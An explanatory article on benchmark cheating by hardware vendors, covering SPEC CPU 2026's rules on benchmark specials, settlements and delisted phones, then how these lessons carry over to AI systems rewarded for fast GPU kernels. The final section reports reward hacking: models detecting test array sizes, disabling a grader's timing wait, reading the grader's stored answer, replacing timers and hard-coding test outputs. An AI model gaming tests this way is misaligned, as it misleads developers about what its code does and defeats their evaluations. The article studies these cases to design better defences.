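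MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine-learning systems, has a narrower rule that forbids systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently. This rule is easier to apply than the TPC's eight questions, but it doesn't cover an optimization that applies to any code with a certain pattern when only the benchmark has that pattern.

### The definition and the four tests

Rule 1.4.2 of SPEC CPU 2026 defines a benchmark special as a performance method "artificially or narrowly tuned to a SPEC benchmark" in a way that doesn't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. A real-world program is widely used, production-quality software that does something useful, or part of such software.

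Two details make the definition harder to get around. First, it covers "magic numbers", fixed values inside an optimization such as the minimum loop length it will work on. An ordinary optimization could therefore become a special if its writer chose such a number to suit one SPEC program. Second, SPEC treats each compiler optimization, together with the checks that decide whether it is legal and worthwhile, as a separate method, so a vendor can't combine a narrow trick with a general optimization and use the general one's gains to justify both.

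| Test | What it looks for | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| A | Recognition of the benchmark, or knowledge taken from it | A special |
| B | A gain of more than 1.75% on independent real-world code | Not a special |
| C | Conditions or techniques too specific for real programs | A special, as a matter of judgment |
| D | Signs of broader usefulness | Not a special, as a matter of judgment |

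A method fails test A if it depends on SPEC-specific information such as a name, path or symbol (a label inside the program). It also fails if the compiler contains pieces of the benchmark's source code, input or output, or if the method relies on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation. Testers may still try many combinations of compiler options and keep the best. An optimization may also check what hardware it is running on.

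In Test B, the vendor times ten runs of an independent program with the method on and ten with it off, then compares the medians. If the median is 100 seconds with the method off, it has to be below about 98.3 seconds with it on.

A method is a special if it meets the conditions of A but not B, and isn't if it meets B but not A. If it meets both or neither, SPEC turns to C and D. SPEC also reserves the right to review odd cases, such as a method that passes test B but still seems to fit the definition of a special.

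Under Test C, SPEC considers whether a method's conditions are so specific that they would rarely hold in a real program. Under Test D, several things count in a method's favor, including a gain on significantly different code, such as other SPEC programs. A program written just to demonstrate the method can count too, but SPEC considers it weaker evidence than real software. It also helps if a community compiler, such as GCC, has accepted the method. Developers outside the vendor make that decision, but they can reverse it. GCC's developers once added the kind of data rearrangement that sped up 179.art and later removed it.

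The new rules give vendors and reviewers much more guidance than the old requirement of a speed-up for "a class of programs". But they are more lenient in one respect, because a speed-up for one piece of one program can now be enough.

### Three earlier cases under the new tests

SPEC didn't write these tests for matrix300 or Geekbench, but applying them to earlier cases shows which questions they settle.

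Cache blocking, the reordering of matrix multiplication that sped up matrix300, should pass. The preprocessor KAP didn't need to recognize the benchmark to apply it, and a scientific program that spent most of its time on large, unblocked multiplications could have gained far more than 1.75%. Any doubt would concern magic numbers such as the block size. A 64-kilobyte cache has room for three blocks of up to 52×52 double-precision numbers, but a compiler writer might have chosen 50 because it divides evenly into matrix300's width of 300. Test D is whether a similar value would also be close to the best choice for some real program. It probably would be, so the compiler would have a good defense whatever the writer's motive.

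Intel's xalancbmk transformation seems to fail test A, because SPEC found that it used advance knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. If Intel could show that the transformation made one independent program 2% faster, both A and B would apply, and SPEC would have to use its judgment under C and D. SPEC's finding that few other programs could benefit would then count against Intel. Outsiders can't analyze the case further without knowing what the transformation did.

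The xalancbmk case also shows a difficulty with the word "only" in test A. Xalan is open-source software, so Intel could have studied its code without seeing SPEC's version. But a compiler writer would normally learn the peculiarities of SPEC's test documents from the benchmark itself. An optimization based on those documents would clearly fail test A, but one based on Xalan's public code might not.

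This could matter more in CPU 2026, which includes versions of the database SQLite, the Python interpreter and two major compilers. An optimization that worked only on SQLite might still help a huge number of people. But the benchmark version of a program can differ from the one people use. The suites' developers replaced processor-specific code with portable code (Madhav, Lee and colleagues, *SPEC CPU*, 2026). A compiler might speed up the portable code without helping users of the original program, which doesn't contain it.

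Intel's Binary Optimization Tool recognized Geekbench by its checksum, which would be a problem under test A if someone tried it on a SPEC program. The result under test B is less clear, because the tool sped up a group of games by about 8% on average, well above 1.75%, and Intel could argue that its methods were general. SPEC would first have to decide whether "the method" was rearranging code, which is a general technique, or applying changes prepared for one file, which is not.

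A separate SPEC rule would make much of this argument unnecessary, because it prohibits software that optimizes programs as they run from recognizing a benchmark by its file name, size, checksum or symbols. Intel might argue that the rule doesn't cover its tool, since Intel prepares the changes before the customer runs the program, but it would have trouble explaining why using a checksum was acceptable.

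### Is a 1.75% gain too easy to show?

SPEC uses the same percentage in its rule for unfinished systems. A company that publishes a score for one must publish a new result if it learns that the finished system will score more than 1.75% lower. That threshold applies to the overall score, while Test B requires a gain of just over 1.75% on one piece of software. In a suite of 14 programs, one program alone would have to run about 27% faster to raise the overall score by 1.75%.

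It may require even less than that, because SPEC lets vendors test a portion of a program. If a loop takes up a tenth of a program's running time, making the loop 1.75% faster speeds up the whole program by less than 0.2%, which no user would notice. The same method could double the speed of a SPEC benchmark and still pass test B, which doesn't compare the two gains.

Vendors also choose which program to present, so they can keep trying programs until one passes, and some will pass by luck. If running times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 2%, and the method has no effect at all, the comparison of medians would still show a gain above 1.75% about once in 20 attempts. A vendor that tried 20 such programs would have a 63% chance of getting at least one pass. The test is much more reliable for programs with steadier running times. With a standard deviation of only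 1%, a false pass would occur less than once in 2,000 attempts.

SPEC has some protection against this because it must be able to review the source code, build scripts and inputs of any program offered as evidence. Repeating the measurement would expose most lucky results, but it is less useful against systematic errors. For example, turning on an optimization can move other code in memory, which may slightly change a program's speed even if the optimization itself does nothing useful.

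A much higher threshold would exclude many honest compiler optimizations, which speed up a typical program by only a percent or two. Compiler writers make progress by combining a lot of these small gains. The rule's bigger weakness is that a gain on one program is enough to satisfy it. Requiring gains on several programs, at least some of them chosen by SPEC, would make it harder to pass by searching for programs that happen to benefit. SPEC could also compare the gain on its own benchmark with the gains elsewhere. A method that makes one benchmark seven times as fast and another program 2% faster deserves more suspicion than one that makes both 2% faster.

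### Keeping the work and the measurements honest

The tests for benchmark specials deal with how a vendor gets its speed. Other rules are meant to ensure that the machine did the required work and that the reported time is typical.

SPEC supplies the source code and the tools that compile, run and check the programs. Testers may modify the source only in very limited circumstances. All the timed runs behind a published result must come from one command, so a tester can't collect each program's best time on different days. Each program's official time is the median of three runs or the slower of two, so a single lucky run can't set it. That rule alone wouldn't stop someone from repeating the entire process and publishing the luckiest result, but other testers are supposed to be able to reproduce the score.

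The tools also compare each program's output with the expected answers, allowing for small rounding differences. Every official run includes two smaller, untimed workloads called "test" and "train", and the tools check their answers too. An unsafe shortcut that gives correct answers on the timed workload may still produce wrong ones on the others. But vendors can study all three workloads in advance, so a careful vendor could make sure the shortcut works on each of them.

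Two machines can both produce correct answers after doing different amounts of work. A program searching for a solution may find it sooner on one machine because of a tiny difference in rounding. Madhav and colleagues had this problem with Gmsh, which divides shapes into small pieces for engineering calculations. The number of steps in one phase could vary by 30%, so they turned that phase off. For MiniZinc, which searches for solutions to puzzles and scheduling problems, they chose problems that have no solution. The program has to rule out every possibility, so it can't finish early by luck. They rejected another solver, HiGHS, because they could guarantee equal work only by giving it a trivial problem.

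Some modern systems learn from a program while it runs. SPEC allows this within a single run but doesn't let the system carry over what it has learned about a specific program to the next run. The benchmarks use the same inputs each time, so a system that remembered enough could recognize the program and print the stored answer. SPEC does permit harmless leftovers, such as partial training from an earlier run in the processor circuits that predict which way a program will branch. It doesn't permit deliberately storing predictions for a particular benchmark and reusing them when that benchmark runs again.

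In feedback-directed optimization, the tester compiles a program, runs it to record which parts are busiest, and compiles it again using that record. SPEC allows this only for peak results, and the recording run must use the "train" workload, not the timed "ref" workload. If the recording run used "ref", the compiler could tune the program to the exact data in the test.

This separation applies to the recording run but not to compiler writers, who can examine the timed data for years before releasing a new version. SPEC therefore needs test A, which covers knowledge of a benchmark that a compiler writer has built into the compiler by hand.

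### Smaller rewards for attacking one program

SPEC can also make narrow optimizations less useful by including more programs in a suite, so that each program affects the score less. Madhav and colleagues cite this as the "1/N rule". Doubling one program's speed ratio multiplies the geometric mean by the *n*th root of 2, where *n* is the number of programs. This factor is 1.072 for ten programs and 1.051 for 14.

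| Suite | Programs in 2017 | Rise from doubling one ratio | Programs in 2026 | Rise from doubling one ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, rate | 10 | 7.2% | 14 | 5.1% |
| Integer, speed | 10 | 7.2% | 13 | 5.5% |
| Floating-point, rate | 13 | 5.5% | 12 | 5.9% |
| Floating-point, speed | 10 | 7.2% | 13 | 5.5% |

The floating-point rate suite lost a program, so a trick on one of its benchmarks now raises the overall score slightly more. In the other suites, the reward for such a trick fell by about a quarter. The smaller reward should discourage vendors from spending months on a modest gain, but it does little to discourage them from pursuing an enormous one. The 77-fold difference between two results' 462.libquantum ratios raised a score based on 12 programs by about 44%, and would still have raised one based on 14 programs by 36%.

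Giving each program several different inputs can help more. The network simulator 853.ns3_s has seven workloads. Suppose they all took the same time and a compiler made just one five times as fast. The whole benchmark would run 13% faster, and the score for its 13-program suite would rise by 0.9%. The same fivefold gain on all seven workloads would raise the score by 13%. A vendor therefore has a good reason to look for an optimization that works on varied data, which is also more likely to help customers.

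The developers also tried to avoid programs that spend most of their time in a few functions. Matrix300 and eqntott had both been easy targets for that reason. A more recent candidate, llama.cpp, runs AI language models and relies heavily on code written for particular processors. After the developers replaced that code with a portable version, the program spent 95% of its time in a single inefficient loop. They left llama.cpp out because speeding up that loop would not have helped people running the real program.

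### No independent auditor

A published result must give enough detail for someone else to reproduce it, including any non-default settings, the compiler options and what those options do. The hardware and software must be available to customers within three months. Companies may publish results without submitting them to SPEC, but any SPEC member can then request the complete result file, and the company has ten working days to provide it.

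A tester may reuse a compiler vendor's description of its options but remains responsible for the description's accuracy. That responsibility is hard to meet for a server maker without access to the compiler's source code.

SPEC reviews results before putting them on its website, but says that it has no independent auditor and assumes the tester is honest. The TPC, by contrast, created a group of certified auditors after the Oracle dispute. They had to approve every result before publication, because withdrawing a bad result later wouldn't undo the harm to competitors.

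Auditors would probably catch some mistakes and false claims at SPEC, but they can only enforce existing rules. Tech Monitor described the disputed Oracle results as "recently audited", but the TPC had no rule against specials at the time. An auditor watching the flagged xFusion test would have seen nothing wrong without investigating Intel's compiler.

SPEC relies more on competitors to examine each other's results. The chipmakers on its CPU committee have the expertise and motive to question a rival's score, but they may also have reasons to hold back. In 2003, McCalpin, then working for IBM, criticized Sun's compiler after admitting that he wasn't sure one of IBM's own optimizations was general enough.

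## Lawsuits, regulators and removed scores

A benchmark's owner can reject a score or put a warning on it, but can't make a company compensate customers. Courts can, and regulators can order a company to change its behavior. American buyers sued Samsung over the Galaxy S4 and Intel over the Pentium 4, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case that partly concerned Intel's compiler. All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the companies had broken the law.

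### Ten dollars for a Galaxy S4

Daniel Norcia sued Samsung in California in 2014. Courthouse News' *Galaxy S4 Phone Claims Survive Trimming* quotes the claim that Samsung "intentionally programmed the Galaxy S4 to fool benchmark apps". Samsung first tried to move the dispute into private arbitration, but lost that argument on appeal. It also argued that it had no legal duty to tell buyers about the code, according to ChannelNews' *Samsung Pays $10 For Scam*. This argument mattered because the judge had cut Norcia's four claims down to part of one, that Samsung had acted unfairly by keeping quiet. The settlement did not resolve whether Samsung had such a duty.

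Samsung agreed to pay $2.8 million to settle with about 367,000 people who bought a 16 GB Galaxy S4 in California between April and July 2013. Each buyer could claim up to $10. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Final Approval, Attorneys' Fees and Costs, and Incentive Award* (2021) describes how the money was divided.

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buyers, who made 7,468 claims | up to $74,680 |
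| Norcia | $3,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | $840,000 |
| Lawyers' expenses | $101,139 |
| Extra administration costs | up to $155,500 |
| A technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley | the rest, about $1.6 million |

Only 2% of eligible buyers made a claim, so less than 3% of the money went to the people Samsung had allegedly misled. The two sides had arrived at $10 by halving the price of the phone's processor, about $20. That is a strange way to measure the harm, because someone who picked the phone for its scores had paid for the whole phone.

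News reports valued the settlement much higher. Android Authority's *Samsung will pay Galaxy S4 owners $10 for benchmark cheating* (2019) put it at $13.4 million, including $10.6 million for a promise about future phones. The judge refused to count the $10.6 million when setting the lawyers' fees because Norcia's expert had tried to measure what Samsung gained from the alleged scheme rather than what the promise was worth to buyers.

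The promise lasted three years, and Samsung had to make its supplier confirm that new phones didn't come with software that detects benchmark apps and boosts their scores. The terms described in the order didn't include independent testing. Samsung admitted no wrongdoing, according to Top Class Actions.

### The Pentium 4 and its benchmarks

According to the final ruling, reproduced in Lawzilla's *Janet Skold, et al. vs. Intel Corporation*, the buyers in the Pentium 4 case alleged that the new chip had scored poorly, so Intel secretly wrote two benchmarks that favored it. Intel allegedly released these tests, WebMark 2001 and SYSmark 2001, through BAPCo, a seemingly independent organization. The buyers also alleged that Intel paid software companies to tune their programs for the chip, and that Hewlett-Packard (HP) promoted the scores and helped hide what Intel had done. *Intel and HP Pentium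 4 Class Action Lawsuit*, from the buyers' law firm Gibbs Mura, adds the allegation that Intel disabled features of the older Pentium III to make the new chip look better.

If the main allegation was true, the bias would have been in the choice of tasks. A renaming test would not have detected it, because the chip would have done all the work at its normal speed under any name.

Janet Skold filed the case in March 2004. A judge refused three times to let it proceed as a class action, but an appeal court reversed the last refusal in 2011. The parties settled in June 2014, the day before the trial was due to start. Intel agreed to pay $15 to each buyer who filled in a form, without requiring a receipt. The payment was a little over 9% of the $160 that Intel charged for the chip.

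By late December 2014, about 38,000 of an estimated 3.3 to 4.7 million eligible buyers had made claims, worth $571,000 in total. Intel also agreed to pay the buyers' lawyers up to $16.45 million and to donate $4 million in computer products to Teach for America, a charity that normally bought computers with Intel processors. The judge acknowledged that a cynic might question how this served the purpose of the lawsuit, but approved it.

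The Register reported that Intel and HP never admitted liability and maintained that both benchmarks were entirely fair. The settlement is weak evidence against them. To win, the buyers would have had to show that the benchmark scores raised the price they paid, and their own lawyers listed this among the risks of going to trial. Intel had already won the dismissal of another California lawsuit over its benchmark practices, according to *Intel Dodges Class Action Over Benchmark Practices* (Bricketto, 2011).

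### A compiler that slowed rivals' chips

In its case against Intel, the FTC (2009) alleged that the company had redesigned its compiler around 2003, when AMD launched its Opteron server chip, so that software it compiled ran slower on rivals' processors. The case was mostly about discounts and threats that allegedly kept computer makers from buying AMD's processors.

A compiler can put two versions of a routine into a program and let the program choose between them when it runs. Here are two ways to choose:

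```
By maker                        By ability
if Intel made this chip         if this chip supports SSE3
    run the fast version            run the fast version
otherwise                       otherwise
    run the slow version            run the slow version
```

Some AMD chips also supported SSE3, a set of processor instructions. Those chips would run the fast version under the rule on the right but the slow version under the rule on the left. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010) describes Intel's compiler as producing different code for different makers' chips in this way.

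The other vendors had raised their own scores, but Intel's compiler could lower a competitor's because several benchmark makers had used it to build their tests. AMD couldn't solve this by writing a better compiler, since users received the benchmarks already compiled. If an Intel chip and an AMD chip could both finish a test in 100 seconds, but the AMD chip ran the slower version of the code and took 127, the Intel chip would look 27% faster.

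In 2008 Intel advertised a 27% lead over an AMD processor on SYSmark 2007. The FTC called this claim misleading, along with claims of 26% and 34% leads on Cinebench, another benchmark. The FTC didn't say how much of each lead came from the compiler, and Intel's chips may have been faster anyway.

AMD's customers also ran ordinary software built with Intel's compiler, and that software was slower too. The benchmark could have been a good guide to the speed of those programs. But it misled people into blaming AMD's chip for the slowdown, and it misled them about the speed of programs built with other compilers. To expose the problem, a tester would have had to make the AMD chip identify itself as an Intel one, since renaming the benchmark wouldn't have worked.

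Intel called the FTC's case "misguided" and said that it was meant to create new rules instead of enforcing existing law. When it settled in 2010, it stressed that this was not an admission of anything, according to Intel's *News Archive*. It is also not obvious that a company should have to tune its compiler for its competitors' products. The remedy in the FTC's *Decision and Order* seems to accept this, since it let Intel keep the slower code as long as customers knew about it. Intel had to:

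- tell customers that its compiler might not optimize equally for other makers' chips, and name the shared instruction sets involved;
- warn readers, whenever it cited a benchmark, that the software "may have been optimized for performance only on Intel microprocessors";
- repay software developers who had relied on its statements and wanted to rebuild their programs with another compiler, up to a total of $10 million.

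The order banned Intel from changing its processors or graphics chips in ways that slowed a rival's product without benefiting Intel's own, but the ban did not cover compilers.

The information for developers was useful because they could switch compilers or override the choice of code. The benchmark warning was much less useful because it had to accompany every benchmark claim, whether or not the compiler had slowed anything, and did not show the size of the effect. Primate Labs' blanket notice on Geekbench results had the same flaw.

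The FTC had no power to fine Intel for antitrust violations, and described its order as "not punitive but rather remedial". It could seek fines if Intel broke the order, which ran for ten years, until late 2020.

### Off the rankings

Benchmark owners can punish a company much faster, by removing its products from their public rankings. AnandTech's *Futuremark Begins Delisting "Cheating" Mobile Devices from 3DMark Database* noted that Futuremark was the first to do this to phones. Futuremark's *3DMark delists Android devices with suspicious scores* (2013) announced that the affected devices would appear at the bottom of its lists, unranked and without scores. Legit Reviews' *Futuremark Delists Android Mobile Devices For Suspicious 3DMark Scores* named the devices.

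| Date | Benchmark owner | Devices removed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Futuremark | Samsung Galaxy Note III and Note 10.1 (2014 edition), HTC One and One mini | Note III: four months |
| September 2018 | UL | Huawei P20, P20 Pro, Nova 3 and Honor Play | Until all users get "Performance Mode" |
| March 2022 | Primate Labs | Samsung Galaxy S10, S20, S21 and S22 series | No end date |
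| April 2026 | UL Solutions | REDMAGIC 11 Pro and 11 Pro+ | No end date reported |

In March 2014 Futuremark (2014) restored the Note III and the Galaxy S4, which it had also removed, after Samsung's Android 4.4 update made them comply. Scores from Android 4.3 stayed off the list. Futuremark concluded that its actions had "paid off". They may have helped, but bad publicity probably mattered too, because Samsung stopped boosting Geekbench in the same update, and Futuremark said that no other benchmark developer had removed devices when the boosting came to light.

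UL (2018) removed Huawei phones from its list within days of AnandTech's report on the company, after finding that some scores were up to 47% higher in the public version of 3DMark than in a private one. The next day, UL and Huawei issued a joint statement in which UL commended the company and the two promised to work together on future benchmarks, but UL kept the phones off its list. Futuremark had issued a similar joint statement with NVIDIA in 2003.

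XDA Developers' *Geekbench accuses Samsung of benchmark manipulation* reported that Primate Labs would keep the Galaxy phones off its Geekbench charts even after Samsung let users turn off the feature that slowed other apps.

Removal is worse for a company than a corrected score, because the phone loses even the place in the ranking it would have earned honestly. But removal affects only one benchmark's list. The phone stays on sale, and old reviews with inflated scores stay online.

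### Did cheating still pay?

Economists often treat deterrence as a simple comparison. Cheating pays, on average, if

gain > chance of being caught × penalty

If a company expects to gain $10 million by cheating and has a one-in-two chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $20 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million.

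Samsung's $2.8 million settlement came to $7.63 for each phone it covered. The phones sold for $249 to $649, according to court papers quoted in PhoneArena's *Some Samsung Galaxy S4 buyers can claim their share*, so Samsung paid between 1.2% and 3.1% of each phone's price. The settlement excluded phones sold outside California or after July 2013.

The Pentium 4 case cost Intel at most about $22 million, including the claims made by December 2014, the donation, lawyers' fees and the cost of notifying buyers. Intel estimated that about 10 million computers with the chip were sold in the US, excluding Illinois, during the period in question, so the case cost it at most about $2.20 per computer, or 1.4% of the chip's price. If the allegations were true and the better scores let Intel charge even $3 more per chip, it earned more from the scores than it paid over the case. The FTC's order cost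 Intel at most $10 million in repayments and $2 million for technical consultants, which together equal less than three hours of its 2010 revenue of about $43.6 billion.

These figures leave out the companies' own legal bills and any damage to their reputations, which could have been larger than the settlements.

The gain is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many customers would have bought something else if they had seen honest scores. Norcia's expert estimated it at $10.6 million, which the judge refused to count. The judge also had concerns about the expert's data and methods, and Norcia's lawyers had an interest in a high figure. If the estimate was roughly right, Samsung paid back about a quarter of what it had gained, which is too little to deter even a company that was certain of being caught. According to Engadget's *Huawei was caught cheating on phone benchmarks (updated)*,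 Huawei's Wang Chenglu implied that the gain was substantial when he suggested that the company would lose sales if it didn't do what its competitors did.

Nobody can calculate the chance of being caught either, because undetected cases are missing from the record, but the known cases show how long some practices lasted. Reviewers exposed the Galaxy S4 about three months after its launch, while MediaTek's list of benchmarks dated back four years when AnandTech found it. The FTC filed its complaint six years after Intel redesigned its compiler, although some software developers had asked Intel about the slowdown earlier. Delay weakens deterrence much as a low chance of being caught does, because the company keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. The courts added more delay, and Samsung's settlement won final approval eight years after the phone went on sale.

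Several companies were caught more than once.

| Company | Earlier case | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 3DMark03, May 2003 | 3DMark03 again, November 2003 |
| Intel | Driver that detected 3DMark Vantage, 2009 | Compiler tuned to a SPEC program, 2024 |
| Samsung | Galaxy S4, July 2013 | Galaxy Note 3, October 2013; slowed apps, 2022 |
| Huawei | Ascend P7 | P20 and other phones, 2018 |
| OnePlus | OnePlus 3T, January 2017 | OnePlus 5, June 2017; slowed apps, 2021 |

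Futuremark removed the Huawei Ascend P7's 3DMark scores, which had been boosted by up to 28%, without much uproar from the industry, according to the UT Austin course slides *Huawei Ascend P7 Disqualified by FutureMark for Cheating 3DMark Benchmark Tests*. Four Huawei phones were removed from the rankings in 2018.

A list of repeat offenders can't show how many companies the penalties deterred. The lull in phone boosting after 2013 suggests that being caught had some effect. It began long before Samsung paid anyone, so the cause was more likely publicity and removed scores than the settlement. Samsung's 2022 case came less than a year after the judge approved its promise not to sell phones with benchmark-boosting software, but the promise probably didn't cover slowing down other apps.

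## What carries over to AI systems rewarded for speed

Courts and regulators took years to act on the vendors' benchmark tricks. Developers who train AI systems to write fast code can act within hours because they control the test and the reward. But the systems can also find new tricks within hours, so developers need to know which of the computer industry's defenses still work at that pace.

Most of the evidence concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that each do one operation on a graphics chip, such as multiplying two matrices. An AI model runs many of them over and over. PyTorch, a free library for building AI models, comes with ready-made kernels, and the AI system usually has to write a faster replacement that gives the same answers.

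### The speed reward

The simplest speed reward has two cases:

- If the new code's output fails a check, the reward is 0.
- If the output passes, the reward is the old running time ÷ the new running time.

If PyTorch takes 10 milliseconds and the new kernel takes 4, the reward is 2.5. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the AI system make many attempts, then adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Other developers leave the system unchanged and use the score to decide which attempts to keep and build on.

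SPEC's speed ratio compares two machines running the same program, so SPEC can forbid almost all changes to the source code. A speed reward compares two programs on the same machine, and the AI system's whole job is to rewrite the code. The output check therefore matters much more than it does for SPEC, because nothing else ensures that the new program does the same work as the old one.

Developers often limit the reward for speed so that huge speed-ups don't dominate training. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026), the reward for a correct kernel simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.8 − speed-up)), which can't exceed 1. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives 0.4 for code that compiles, another 1 for correct answers, and up to 1.5 for speed.

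| Measured speed-up | Plain ratio | Tehrani and colleagues | AMDKernelVault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.96 | 2.9 |
| 374 | 374 | 1.00 | 2.9 |

The choice of old program matters more than SPEC's choice of reference machine. SPEC's scores only compare machines with one another, but kernel researchers also want to know whether a new kernel is faster than the old program, meaning a ratio above 1, and a slow old program makes that easy to achieve. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven AI models on KernelBench, a suite of 250 kernel-writing problems. The standard procedure timed PyTorch with a fast mode for matrix multiplication switched off. After the researchers turned it on and tightened the output checks, the best model's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower on average than PyTorch's.

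Kernel researchers have also revived the old argument about averages. *LLM4LLM* (2026) lists an arithmetic mean speed-up of 10.2 and a geometric mean of 2.6 for a system called KernelBlaster. A few very large speed-ups can produce a gap like that, and those are the results most worth checking.

### Four cases from 2025 and 2026

The largest speed-up Zhang and colleagues saw, 374 times, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one of the easiest problems, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. KernelBench drew its test numbers from between 0 and 1, so the right answer was always the same as the input. GPT-5.5's code returned the array unchanged if it measured exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test, and ran a real kernel for any other size. NVIDIA's clip planes in 3DMark03 worked in much the same way, removing scenery that was sure to be out of view only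 with the benchmark's fixed camera.

NVIDIA has since had to guard against such tricks in its own testing. In *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), its researchers had AI agents optimize kernels for 235 problems taken from real AI models. Automatic checks and an AI judge rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, for gaming the test.

| What the code did | Submissions | Closest vendor practice |
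|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers | 259 | ATI's reduced Quake III textures |
| Replaced the functions that measure time | 134 | None |
| Moved work to a queue the timer didn't watch | 100 | None |
| Saved the answer during the check and replayed it when timed | 67 | None, though SPEC's rules forbid it |
| Other methods | 29 | Various |

The first row includes the least clear-cut cases. Some problems don't need 32-bit precision, and Lin and colleagues allow 16-bit arithmetic if the answers stay within tight limits.

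METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an attack by OpenAI's o3 model on its grader. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had asked o3 to write a fast kernel for a graphics chip. A computer's main processor hands work to the graphics chip and carries on without waiting, so a grader has to make it wait for the chip to finish before reading the clock. o3's code disabled that wait. It also searched the running grading program for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. The kernel therefore appeared almost instant and perfectly accurate. None of the vendor cases went this far. ATI and NVIDIA changed what happened during the test, but they didn't tamper with the timing or the correct answers.

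The fourth case is more like matrix300. An appendix to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that spent up to 100 steps improving each of 43 kernels. The agents saw only how fast a kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used each kernel to train a full AI model and measured whether training sped up. In 73.8% of the optimizations, the kernel ran faster by itself but either failed in training or didn't speed it up. The paper calls all of these reward hacking, which seems too broad. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time, making it 10% faster speeds up training by less than 0.5%, and ordinary variation between runs could hide that. Other kernels were useless for training because the agent had switched off calculations that training needs.

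Lin and colleagues list no exploit like the phones' boosted clock speeds. A phone maker controls its phones' clock speed, but an AI system's code usually runs on a machine that the developer controls.

### How an AI system differs from a vendor

NVIDIA needed weeks or months to bring its 3DMark03 scores back up after each patch, but three graphics chips each running one test a minute can try more than 4,000 kernels in a day. If one attempt in a thousand finds an exploit, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The exploit then becomes more common because it earns a higher reward. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that once an agent games one attempt, its later attempts tend to do the same. In Zhao and colleagues' kernel study, the gap between success on the isolated test and success in real training grew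 from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. In another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, an agent had to write a compiler. One version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests. Another looked up stored answers to the test programs and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the second version because it had a higher score.

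Some models seem to know that they are breaking the rules. METR showed o3 a cheating plan o3 had produced and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention. The model answered "no" every time. Yet its code for the faked kernel contained comments explaining the shortcut, while no vendor explained its shortcuts in its advertisements. METR saw much more evidence of models knowing that a method was unwanted than of models trying to hide it.

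An AI system also has no customers to lose, and nobody can sue it. METR pays human testers for high scores on the same kinds of tasks, and knows of only one who cheated the way the models do. The comparison is a bit unfair because people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few did that. Still, it suggests that something restrains people but not models, and that developers can't count on embarrassment to keep a model from cheating.

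An AI developer's big advantage is access to the code. More than two years after SPEC's ruling, nobody outside Intel has been able to examine its optimization for SPEC's xalancbmk program. By contrast, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's in February 2025, a Twitter user read some of them and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw to avoid the correctness check (Import AI, 2025). Reading thousands of kernels takes a lot of work, so developers often give the job to another AI model. That model doesn't always have source code to read. Some submissions to Lin and colleagues, for example, contained compiled machine code disguised as text.

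### Altered copies and hidden inputs

The renaming test is easy to adapt. GPT-5.5's ReLU code recognized the benchmark by the size of the array, so the developer can change the size slightly and measure the speed again. The 374-fold gain should then have vanished. Zhang and colleagues point out that checking only the answers at other sizes would have found no errors, because the code ran a real kernel at those sizes.

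They had good reason to keep the sizes fixed, since honest programmers also tune kernels for particular sizes. A kernel that loses a tenth of its speed on a slightly larger array may be legitimate. The developer has to decide how big a loss is suspicious, much as SPEC had to decide how narrow an optimization could be.

Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied the inputs by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and gave no credit to a kernel that failed on any version. Multiplying by −1 exposed the ReLU trick. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had a kernel that passed the ordinary check but failed the new ones. Not all of these kernels were tricks. One from GPT-5.5 used a formula that loses accuracy when the numbers are much larger or smaller than expected, a mistake that human programmers make too.

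Hidden inputs work better here than they could for SPEC, which has to give vendors the data to run the test. An AI developer can keep the data secret and draw new numbers every time, which requires a few more runs of each kernel. Secrecy becomes less effective, though, if the system keeps learning which attempts failed, because it can then adapt to the hidden inputs by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues' three multiplications are also public now, so a future model could prepare for them.

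Wrong answers seem to slip through most current checks. Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, ran twelve stricter checks on 2,638 kernels that another system had accepted and found 39.5% of them broken in ways that no allowance for rounding would justify. However, *EvilGenie*, a 2025 benchmark based on programming puzzles, found that an AI judge reading the code caught more cheating than hidden tests did. A judge can still miss a subtle arithmetic error, and hidden tests can't detect a kernel that gives the right answers but falsifies its timing.

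### Gains in other programs

SPEC's second test for a benchmark special is whether an optimization speeds up independent software. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they moved kernels into real training runs. This defense comes closest of all the borrowed ones to measuring what the developer wants, but training a model even briefly takes far longer than timing one kernel, so a developer can't easily do it for thousands of attempts a day. Measurement noise also hides small honest gains.

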